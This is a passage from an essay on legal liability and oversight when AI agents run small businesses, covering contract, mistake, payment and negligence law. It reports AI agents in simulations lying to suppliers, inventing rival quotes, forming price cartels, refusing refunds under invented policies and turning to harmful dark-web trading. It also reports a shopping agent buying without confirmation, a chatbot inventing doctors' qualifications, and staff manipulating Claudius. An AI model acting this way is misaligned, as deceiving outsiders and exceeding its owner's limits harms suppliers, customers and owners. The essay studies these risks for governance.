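|---|---|---|---|
| The owner had honoured similar leases from the same company | Bound | Bound | Bound, through apparent authority |
| The leasing company is new to the café, does not know the limit and has dealt only with the agent | Bound | Bound, unless the company should have realised that the owner did not expect the lease | Probably not bound |
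| The leasing company knew about the limit | Probably not bound, since it could not reasonably think the owner agreed | Not bound, if the owner could not reasonably have expected the lease | Not bound |

The approaches differ most in the middle case. Under the tool approach, the owner needs an excuse to escape the lease, while the rules on authority require the leasing company to prove that the agent had authority. This gives the company a reason to telephone the owner before leasing out a machine for three years. A call seems fair to expect for a $21,600 lease, though it would be unreasonable for a box of napkins. However, the owner chose to use the agent and, unlike the leasing company, could have blocked its access to the signing software.

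Article 8 helps the owner only if the owner could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. According to UNCITRAL, the first condition depends on what a reasonable business could have expected, not on what this owner actually thought. That condition may become hard for owners to meet. Blycha and colleagues argue, in the context of negligence, that businesses ought to know agents can exceed their instructions because such incidents have been published. If a court accepted the same argument under Article 8, the rule would help owners less as these failures became better known.

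Under American law, the owner could also argue that no person intended to sign the lease. Most states require a signature on a contract that cannot be performed within a year, and UETA defines an electronic signature as one that a person makes or adopts "with the intent to sign". A possible reply, based on UETA's comments, is that the intent came from setting up and using the agent. That reply is convincing for an agent whose job includes signing leases, but less so for one that was told not to sign them.

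The owner also needs to object quickly. If the café learns about the lease and keeps using the machine for months, a court may find that the café has ratified the deal. Businesses that trade with each other regularly can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance whether an agent's unexpected acts will bind them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides several alternative clauses for this.

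### Orders placed by mistake

A business cannot cancel a contract just because its agent bought something useless. The canned tomatoes were exactly what Mona had ordered, at the price the seller had quoted. The law of mistake covers narrower cases, such as a misplaced decimal point.

When only one side is mistaken, English law generally lets that side out of the contract only if the other side knew the terms were wrong. American law can also release a party that was mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. It does not do so if the mistaken party bore the risk of the error, and an owner who let an agent place orders without any checks may have taken on that risk.

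In Proskauer's example, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. A seller with one customer who normally buys two boxes might have reason to suspect an error. An online warehouse that ships thousands of orders a day probably would not, particularly if no human reads them.

UETA has its own rule on errors, in section 10, which mostly protects people who deal with machines. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the agent gave no chance to correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. A customer who mistyped an order to an automated shop could use this rule, but the shop's owner could not use it to undo an error made by the shop's own agent.

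The leading case on mistakes in automated trading is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight cut its pricing program off from outside market data, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, which meant buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was available.

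A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, was almost the only seller left. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the normal rate, for times when market data ran short. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether without any human deciding to make the trades. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken and B2C2 must have known it. Since the programs had no knowledge of their own, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. When he set the fallback price, he did not believe that only a mistaken buyer would accept it. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2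 by reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's method is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. The trial judge had limited his reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and someone had deliberately written the figure of 10 bitcoin into B2C2's code. Nobody writes an AI agent's prices into its code like this. The developer trains the model, the operator writes general instructions and the owner sets a goal, and perhaps none of them ever thought about the price in dispute.

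Suppose a supplier's sales agent receives an order for 6,000 napkins from a tiny café, notes in its reasoning that the figure looks wrong and ships them anyway. If only human knowledge counts, the supplier didn't know the figure looked wrong, because nobody read the note. Mance's approach would give the café a better chance, since a reasonable person who saw the order might have questioned it. UNCITRAL's working group discussed a rule on whose state of mind should count when a system is automated, and one suggestion was to consider how the system was designed and put into operation. The final text leaves the question to judges.

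### Promises to customers

Agents also make statements that customers rely on. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and the tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

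Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz says the case suggests that companies will not be able to disclaim responsibility for AI tools they chose to deploy. The ruling is a persuasive example, but it does not bind courts, even in British Columbia.

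The ruling rested on negligent misrepresentation and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. This tort requires a false statement, a lack of reasonable care, and reasonable reliance by the person who suffered the loss. Air Canada lost partly because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly would have had a better defence.

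A customer who sues for breach of contract does not have to prove carelessness. If Claudius offers a drink for $2 and a customer accepts, the price is a term of the sale, even if Anthropic tested the agent carefully. The employees who tricked Claudius into giving them free goods would have a weak claim, whether for breach of contract or for carelessness. They knew the shop had not meant to be so generous, and they would struggle to show that they reasonably relied on promises they had manipulated Claudius into making.

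### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California, had to decide who acts when an AI agent visits a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. A district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, and Perplexity appealed.

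The appeal depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person", and concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The court therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win and lifted the injunction.

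The court was also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser. Its ruling still leaves them exposed to other claims. In comments on McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where users stand if Perplexity is not responsible. A footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. If a café's agent broke the terms of a wholesaler's website, the café might therefore face a claim for breach of contract.

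The decision fits the tool approach to contracts but is weak authority for it. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They ruled on access under two computer-misuse statutes and did not consider who must pay for an unwanted purchase. They also left tort claims open. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the court was assessing Amazon's chances on an early record. HaystackID notes that the lawsuit continues in the district court.

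The court left open whether an AI company would be the one gaining access if it controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted Amazon directly. Wu argues that these distinctions are a poor basis for a lasting rule because agents increasingly run on the AI company's own computers. An agent that manages a shop day and night may well do so. Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for, and would presume that it has the user's permissions until the website shows that the AI company was pursuing its own aims. An agent placing a café's routine orders is clearly acting for the café. The test is harder to apply if the agent's operator also collects suppliers' prices for its own database while the agent shops.

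### Payments the owner did not want

An owner who wants to undo a payment can ask the seller for a refund or dispute the charge with the card issuer. An incident with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, shows why both can fail. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen without asking him first, paying about $31, including fees, through the delivery service Instacart. OpenAI had designed Operator to seek confirmation before a purchase and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

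Instacart received a normal order from Fowler's own account, so it had little reason to suspect a mistake. The card issuer would also have had a good defence if Fowler had disputed the charge. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use is unauthorised only if another person uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. Fowler did benefit, because he received the eggs. If Operator was a tool, no other person used the card. If a court compared it to a human assistant, the fact that Fowler had let it use an account with a saved card would support apparent authority.

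A different federal law, with a similar definition, covers debit cards and bank transfers. It generally does not protect a customer who gave someone the means of access and had not yet told the bank that the person's permission had ended. A customer who gives an agent their bank login would probably face the same objection, although the law was written with people in mind. The customer's case is stronger if a thief steals the card details from the agent and uses them elsewhere.

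A business has less protection than Fowler did. The $50 limit covers business credit cards, but a company with cards for ten or more employees can agree with the issuer to waive it. Federal rights to dispute credit card billing errors do not generally extend to business credit, and federal debit card protections apply only to accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. European Union law lets banks and business customers agree to drop several equivalent protections. Luna's purchases on its company credit card would have been hard to dispute even under the consumer rules, because Andon Labs had given Luna the card to buy stock.

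The business has a better claim if the agent pays money the business didn't owe, for example by paying the same invoice twice. English and American law generally allow a payer to recover a mistaken payment from whoever received it, unless the recipient has already spent the money in good faith and repayment would therefore be unfair. That claim would not have helped Fowler, because Instacart had delivered what Operator ordered.

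## Who keeps the agent within its role

An owner usually has to pay for whatever its agent orders, so the owner has good reason to prevent bad orders. It can't do this alone, because other companies control much of what shapes the agent's behavior. AI researchers use the term alignment for getting an agent to do what people intend, within the limits they set. In a business, the developer, the operator and the owner each do part of that work.

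### What each company can change and see

Training shapes habits that the agent brings to every job, such as how readily it lies to a supplier or gives in to a customer. Only the developer can change that training. The developer can also test for these habits before release, though not against a particular café's menu or stock room.

These habits can change quickly between versions. Andon Labs tests models by having them run a simulated vending machine business. Its May post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and that the company found none of those models' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. In July it tested Claude Opus 5, which invented rival quotes to get lower prices from suppliers. By September it was testing Opus 5.5, which refused to join cartels but still lied to suppliers.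 An owner who checked their agent in May and then accepted automatic upgrades could, by August, have had an agent that was much less honest with suppliers, even if the instructions hadn't changed.

The operator writes the agent's instructions and sets any spending limits. Small choices of wording matter. For example, Anthropic told Claudius to make a profit by stocking "popular products", which left the agent to decide whether one joke about a tungsten cube was evidence of demand for metal cubes.

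An operator can also write rules into the instructions, but the agent may break them when they conflict with its goal. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tests this with a purchasing agent called Penny in a simulated company. Penny's instructions stressed low costs and reliable delivery, but also included a rule from the legal department about ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Penny had to buy toner from one of five vendors, and saving money conflicted with following the rule. The researchers found that how they framed a rule and the social signals around it affected compliance. Changing the product to something more or less critical made little difference.

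Clear prohibitions help. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cites a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which an explicit instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model. A limit outside the model is more dependable. An agent might overlook a written rule against spending more than $500, but a bank card with a $500 limit will decline a $600 payment.

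The owner chooses the goal and supervises the results. The owner's staff can see what is on the shelves, but an owner who rents an agent usually sees only its orders and bills, not the reasoning behind a purchase. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* points out that outsiders can only partly observe a system's training aims, instructions and operating environment. Even when a developer publishes its principles, readers still can't tell how the model weighs them against profit. The paper concludes that people need to test how a system behaves as well as read its documents.

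The operator is usually best placed to run such tests, because it can spread the cost over many customers. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $476 in model fees with Opus 5.5, so six runs would cost $2,856. That is a lot for one café to spend every time its agent's model changes, but very little for a software company with 1,000 cafés as customers. The operator would still need each owner to tell it about unusual facts, such as a kitchen without a stove.

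### Agents told to maximise profit

An owner can cause trouble by giving an agent a goal that sounds harmless. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes how Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, and the doctoral student Harper Jung worked with Andon Labs to test 20 commercial AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Each model ran a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. It had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and handle complaints. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited cheating.

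Some agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, or invented company policies against returns. In other runs, four agents shared a market and could email each other. Three of them formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel ended when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war". Soltes concluded from the agents' reasoning logs that they had cheated deliberately to increase profits.

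The logs also showed that charging agents for computing affected customers. Each agent paid $2 a day to operate plus a fee for the text it processed, so considering a complaint carefully reduced its profit. Agents that had at first weighed each refund request began to reject most requests, often without looking at them. The operator could remove this incentive by paying for complaint handling from a separate budget, but the developer couldn't, because it doesn't decide how a business charges its agent for computing.

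Harvard reports a "broad pattern" of misconduct but no rates, so it is unclear how often a typical agent cheated customers. Some figures are available from Andon Labs' July 2026 test of Claude Opus 5, which played six games against other models. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid them $655 and still won. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rival agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for another model, Kimi. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games.

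Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing products between competitors or setting minimum prices. The agents in Project Vend's onion deal stopped once somebody told them about the law, whereas Opus 5 made these proposals after it had already recognised the legal risk.

The results don't show that an agent has to cheat to make high profits. Running without rivals, Opus 5 ended the simulated year with an average of $11,182. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. GPT-6 Sol came close, with $14,428, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. An owner who looked only at the bank balance could not have told which of the two GPT-6 models had lied.

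Falling profits may be a more useful warning. In Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues' *Claude Coke* (2026), a project at ETH Zurich, agent-run businesses often went bankrupt in simulation. The pressure to recover losses affected which tools the agents chose, and some of the ways to make money were harmful, such as trading on the dark web. An owner can usually see that a business is running out of cash, even without understanding the agent's reasoning. The owner could then add money, close the business or take over the decisions before the agent looks for other ways to recover.

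### How delegation affects the person who delegates

In these simulations, the researchers chose the goal. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what people choose when they can delegate, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could cheat by exaggerating. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16% chose full honesty when they could set a machine's goal on a scale between accuracy and profit.

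Participants who set the dial towards profit could benefit from a lie without telling it or even asking for it. A shop owner who tells an agent to maximise profit, and doesn't ask how, is in a similar position. The owner may not want customers to lose their refunds, but the instruction allows it.

The researchers also gave written instructions to human and machine assistants. The machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully unethical ones. Prohibitions tailored to the task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. So an owner who replaces a human buyer with an agent may lose the protection of the buyer's own reluctance to cheat. However, rolling dice for small sums is very different from running a café, and the newer models in the vending machine tests vary greatly in how honestly they behave.

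### What simulations can show about real shops

In a simulation, researchers can give many models the same problem and see facts that a real supplier would keep private. The results are therefore good evidence of what an agent can do and how models compare, but much weaker evidence of how often a real shop's agent would cheat.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores each model only on its bank balance at the end of the year. A shop whose customers could leave bad reviews or sue would have more to consider. In the Opus 5 test, agents could report problems to management by email, but TechRepublic says every message received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. The site compares this to companies with weak procedures for raising concerns. The comparison is fair, but because nobody intervened, the test can't show how Opus 5 would have behaved under a manager who answered.

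The real machines had nearly the opposite problem. Andon Labs had installed seven of them in the offices of AI companies and related businesses by August 2025, and their agents tended to put pleasing customers ahead of profit. Even Seymour Cash, the agent that supervised Claudius, was generous with refunds. These agents ran on older models than the simulated ones, and real customers could keep arguing with them. A colleague on Slack is much harder to ignore than a simulated customer who sends one complaint by email. Their generosity therefore doesn't prove that newer agents would pay refunds, but it does show that stinginess in a simulation doesn't automatically carry over to a real shop.

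Andon Labs' agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices during a real vending machine pilot, and several newer models did the same in simulation. Having evidence from both settings makes this one of the better-supported risks. A supplier can rarely check what a competitor charged.

Price fixing is harder to predict because it needs at least two participants. *CoffeeBench* (2026) had six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. It gave both roasters the same revenue target and then changed the model behind one of them. Whether misconduct occurred depended on both the agent that proposed it and the agent that received the proposal. An operator that tests its agent only against honest competitors could therefore miss a problem that appears when a less honest one enters the market.

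### Gaps in an agent's instructions

Even with better testing, nobody can write instructions for every situation. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt examines this difficulty using what economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent knows more than the principal, here the owner, about what it is doing. The owner has to leave it some discretion, because instructions that covered everything would take as long as doing the work. The agent may use that discretion to serve someone else's interests, or to hand tasks to other agents that the owner never chose.

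Employers normally respond with incentives such as bonuses, with supervision, and with the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt doubts that these remedies work well on AI agents, whose decisions can be hard to interpret and too fast for people to follow. Incentives would not have fixed Luna's failure to enforce its attendance policy, for example, because Luna had lost track of the policy.

Kolt's doubts about supervision are only partly convincing, because software can leave a much fuller record than a human employee does. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. No employer could apply that test to a human buyer. But few café owners would find time to read the full record, since each firm in *CoffeeBench* took hundreds or thousands of actions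 in 90 days.

In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientist Mark Riedl and law professor Deven Desai liken value alignment in computer science to implied authority in agency law. Value alignment means getting a system to act on what people want when the stated goal is incomplete. An owner who asks for cheap bread presumably doesn't want stale bread, and both a well-aligned system and a sensible human buyer would avoid buying it.

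They argue, however, that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with. Loyalty matters when more than one company can influence the agent. For example, a developer might build an agent to favour the developer's partner shops, and the owner might never notice if the prices were only slightly higher than they could have been. Human agents must generally disclose such conflicts of interest, and a contract could require the operator to disclose them too.

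Duties to outsiders raise the opposite problem, since an agent can harm outsiders by serving its owner too well. In one simulated run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had agreed with its supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. An owner who cared only about costs would have been pleased with these results, so making the agent more faithful to that owner's wishes would not have protected the suppliers.

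### Agents that obey the law over their owners

One way to protect outsiders is to build agents that refuse to break the law, even when the owner tells them to. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), which warns about "AI henchmen" that would do anything for their principals. The threat of a fine or prison restrains many human employees but doesn't directly restrain software. The paper also proposes that the law treat AI agents as having duties without granting them the rights of a person.

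For a shop, this means that the agent would refuse to fix prices even if its owner asked it to. That refusal would have to come mostly from the developer's training, because an owner who wanted a cartel would have no reason to prohibit one. Opus 5's behaviour shows why knowing the law isn't enough, but the change in Opus 5.5 suggests that a model's conduct can improve. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea each time.

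A serious objection is that the law is often unclear, and an agent that refuses whenever there is legal risk would be of little use. Price fixing between competitors is an easy case, but it is harder to say whether a café's advertisement exaggerates too much, or whether messaging a barista at 9 p.m. breaks a rule on working time. Lawyers might disagree, and the answer could differ between Stockholm and San Francisco. If the developer settles such questions in training, it takes over legal judgments that the owner would normally make and answer for.

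Contract law creates a further difficulty because English and American courts usually let a business break a contract if it pays compensation. Suppose a café is losing $1,000 a month on a supply deal and could leave it by paying $2,000. An agent that treated every broken contract as forbidden would keep the deal, which would cost the café more and perhaps do little for the supplier.

The proposal works best if the agent refuses only clear and serious violations and passes doubtful cases to a person. That would have stopped the cartels without making the developer resolve every question of employment or advertising law. It also requires someone at the business to be available to answer.

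### Legal duties to supervise

The European Union's AI Act will require some businesses to provide that person. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover AI that selects job applicants, decides on promotions or dismissals, monitors and evaluates workers' performance, or allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. EU legislators postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

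The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and report the problem. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

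Providers have a separate duty to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their decisions and stop them. This division makes sense because a café supervisor can't stop a system if the provider built no way to do so.

These duties would cover Mona's hiring of baristas in 2026, but not its purchase of 6,000 napkins. An owner might not realise that a new task has made an agent high-risk. Suppose the bakery that rents a purchasing agent asks it to choose a new assistant from 40 applicants. Under the Act, a business that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the duties of a provider, including technical documentation and risk management. A single message might therefore give the bakery duties it could not realistically meet. The operator could prevent this by blocking recruitment tasks unless it has prepared the agent for them.

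EU data protection law already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If an agent dismissed a barista in Stockholm without human involvement, that rule would probably apply. It might still apply if a manager approved the dismissal without considering it.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, covers a wider range of tasks but is voluntary. It advises organisations to assess the risks before deploying an agent, restrict its access to tools and data, and decide which actions need human approval. It suggests requiring approval for actions with high stakes or permanent effects, and warns that people who supervise automated systems can come to trust them too much. A café that followed this advice would probably have a person approve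 a three-year lease, which the AI Act's high-risk rules would not require.

### The cost of approving every decision

Soltes told Harvard that the simplest solution may be to hold the managers who oversee an agent responsible for what it does. He added that many of the savings from automation begin to disappear if a human must take part in every decision. An example with invented but plausible numbers illustrates how far this applies to a café's purchases.

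Suppose the agent places 180 small orders a month, averaging $50 each, and 20 large ones, averaging $500 each, for a total of $19,000. It gets 2% of orders wrong, and each mistake wastes half the order's value. A manager who costs $30 an hour needs four minutes, or $2, to check an order and catches 80% of the mistakes.

Checking an order saves an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8%, of its value. That is 40 cents on a $50 order, so a $2 check costs more than it saves. The check breaks even at $250, because 0.8% of $250 is $2. If all the small orders are below that value and all the large ones are above it, the monthly costs are as follows.

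| Policy | Cost of checking | Remaining loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $190 | $190 |
| Check orders above $250 | $40 | $110 | $150 |
| Check every order | $400 | $38 | $438 |

Checking every order is the worst choice here, but it doesn't remove all the savings. If the manager would need ten minutes to place each order without an agent, the work would cost $1,000 a month. Checking all the agent's orders would use up $400 of that, before counting the agent's fees. The manager's attention is also limited. If checking all 200 orders made the manager careless enough to catch only 40% of mistakes, the checks would prevent $76 of losses, less than the $80 prevented by carefully checking just the 20 large orders.

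The right threshold depends on how reliable the agent is. If 10% of its orders were wrong, checking would be worth its cost for any order above $50. An owner might therefore start with a low threshold, raise it as evidence of the agent's reliability builds up, and lower it when the developer replaces the model.

The limit also has to apply to the right amount. If an agent split its purchases as Mona once did, ten orders of $240 would pass a $250 limit although they add up to $2,400. Applying the limit to each supplier's weekly total would catch them. A three-year lease should count at its full cost, even though the first payment is small.

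A spending limit would not have stopped Mona's emails to the licensing office, because they cost nothing to send. TechRepublic recommends that a person review actions that affect outsiders, including claims made to suppliers and refusals of refunds, once they pass a set level of risk or value. For small refunds, a fixed rule may be cheaper. The payment software could refund every claim below $5 without involving the agent, and a manager could look for customers who claim suspiciously often.

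But the calculation that justified checking large orders doesn't justify checking refused refunds. If a manager spends $2 checking a refusal and finds that the café owes the customer $3, the café is $5 worse off than if nobody had checked, unless the customer would have complained publicly or stopped coming. An owner who counts only its own losses will supervise too little when customers, workers or suppliers bear the losses from a mistake, unless those harmed can make the business pay.

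## When the owner must pay customers, workers and other outsiders

Outsiders can often make the business pay, but what they must prove varies widely. An underpaid barista needs little more than a payslip and a record of hours to prove a claim. A customer who follows an agent's bad advice may have to show what the owner did wrong, and a prosecutor may have to show what somebody intended.

### A customer with food poisoning

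Emrah Karakaya asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer of the Stockholm café got food poisoning. Suppose Mona tells a barista to keep selling the café's egg sandwiches a day longer than is safe, to reduce waste. A customer eats one, spends three days in bed and loses 6,000 kronor in wages.

The customer first has to link the illness to the sandwich, which can be the hardest step because people eat several meals a day and some infections take days to cause symptoms. A laboratory test, evidence that other customers also fell ill, and Mona's written message to the barista would all help. A human manager might have given the same instruction aloud and left no record.

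Food-safety law puts the duty on whoever controls the food business. In the EU, that person or company must sell only safe food, withdraw food found to be unsafe, keep procedures for controlling hazards such as bacteria, and train staff suitably. Mona obtained the café's food-handling permit, according to Brooks, but Andon Labs controls the business and so must meet these duties.

Inspectors can enforce them by closing the café or seeking a penalty, but the customer wants compensation. The simplest way to get it is through product liability. Under EU rules from 1985, which Sweden has put into its own law, a producer must pay when its defective product injures somebody. Food counts as a product, and a café that makes a sandwich is its producer. The customer has to prove the defect, the illness and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. This is true whether Mona or a barista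 decided to keep the sandwich.

The claim is more complicated if the café bought the sandwich ready-made. A seller can usually avoid this strict liability by naming the producer or its supplier, and the producer has a defence if the sandwich was probably safe when it left the factory. If the sandwich went bad in the café's fridge, the customer might have to rely on negligence. But under English and American law, a business that sells food also generally promises the buyer that the food is fit to eat. The buyer can sue on that promise without proving carelessness, though a friend who shared the sandwich may not be able to.

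So in the ordinary case, the answer to Karakaya's question is Andon Labs, as it would be if a human managed the café.

### Negligence in choosing and supervising an agent

Having an AI manager matters more when there is nothing wrong with the food. Customers at the café can ask Mona questions by telephone. Suppose Mona tells a customer with a nut allergy that a pastry contains no nuts, and the customer ends up in hospital. The pastry was properly made, but it contained almonds. The customer could argue that the wrong answer made it defective, because product liability law takes account of how a seller presents a product. The more direct claim is that the owner was negligent.

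The owner may have been careless before the café opened, by choosing an agent without testing it on allergy questions or by not giving it a list of ingredients. The owner may also have been careless later, by ignoring the agent's earlier wrong answers. Courts weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. An allergic reaction can kill, and instructing the agent to pass every allergy question to a barista is almost no burden, so this owner would probably lose.

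On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeal court, reasoned similarly in a case against a clinic that offered cosmetic treatments. The clinic's chatbot had told a user that its two managing directors, who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has that qualification. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. According to the judgment, the clinic argued that it could not have foreseen the error because it had given the chatbot accurate texts.

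The judges replied that patients were obviously likely to ask about qualifications, and that a careful business would have realised the chatbot might invent an answer. After the complaint, the clinic stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, so it could have done the same before launch. An outside company had built the chatbot, but the clinic had to answer for that company's mistakes too. The court rested its decision mainly on a stricter rule, and all these points were part of a fallback argument under unfair-competition law. They are still a useful guide to what a court may expect of an owner, at least for questions that customers are bound to ask. An owner has a better defence when an agent makes an error that nobody would have thought to test for.

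The customer may also struggle to find out what the owner did. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says a court could infer fault just because a self-driving car ran a red light, without examining the car's data. A court might likewise infer fault if Mona's answer contradicted the café's ingredient list. That inference would be weaker if the owner could show that the agent had answered 10,000 similar questions correctly.

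Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to show fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo was talking about developers, but a court reluctant to hold a developer strictly liable would probably feel the same about a café that rents an agent.

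### The case for treating the agent like an employee

Vicarious liability would spare the customer that inquiry. It could apply as usual in the sandwich example, because the barista is an employee and may have been careless to sell an old sandwich. Swedish courts can even hold an employer liable when someone on the staff was clearly careless but nobody can tell who. In the allergy example, however, the mistake was Mona's and not an employee's, and in the UKJT's view an employer is not vicariously liable for an AI system.

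That result gives owners a reason to replace people with software. Suppose a human manager's careless mistakes would cost customers $1,000 a year. The owner would have to pay all of it, however well it had trained the manager. Now suppose an AI agent would cause $1,500 of harm a year, but customers could prove that the owner itself was negligent for only 40% of that amount. The owner would pay $600. Switching to the agent would save the owner $400 a year, but total harm would rise by $500 and customers would be left with $900 of losses.

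Extending the employer's rule to AI agents would remove that advantage. A court could then make the owner pay if a human manager would have been careless to give Mona's answer.

The opposing view is that holding owners liable for their own negligence is enough. An owner who picks an unreliable agent or ignores its mistakes is already liable, and the less reliable the agent is, the more supervision a court will expect. Opponents can also object to comparing the agent with a human, because an agent might make far fewer mistakes than a person and yet make a few that no sensible person would. If a court called each of those careless, the owner would in effect be strictly liable for them, even though customers were safer overall.

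This reply works well when the owner could have taken a cheap precaution, as in the allergy example, but it doesn't deal with mistakes that happen despite reasonable care. A café owner pays for a well-trained barista's occasional mistakes because the owner profits from the barista's work and can spread the cost over all the café's customers. Both reasons apply equally to an agent. The objection about the standard is stronger for tasks that people don't do, such as comparing hundreds of suppliers in a minute, because there is no human manager to compare the agent with.

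### Treating the agent's words as the company's own

German courts have avoided the problem by treating what an AI system writes as the company's own conduct. This was the main ground of the Hamm decision. The judges considered the chatbot a technical means of talking to patients, not a third party, because the clinic ran it and could decide how it communicated. The clinic had therefore broken the rules itself, and its care in supervising the chatbot did not matter. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the decision with *Moffatt*, in which the Canadian tribunal also refused to treat a chatbot as separate from the company.

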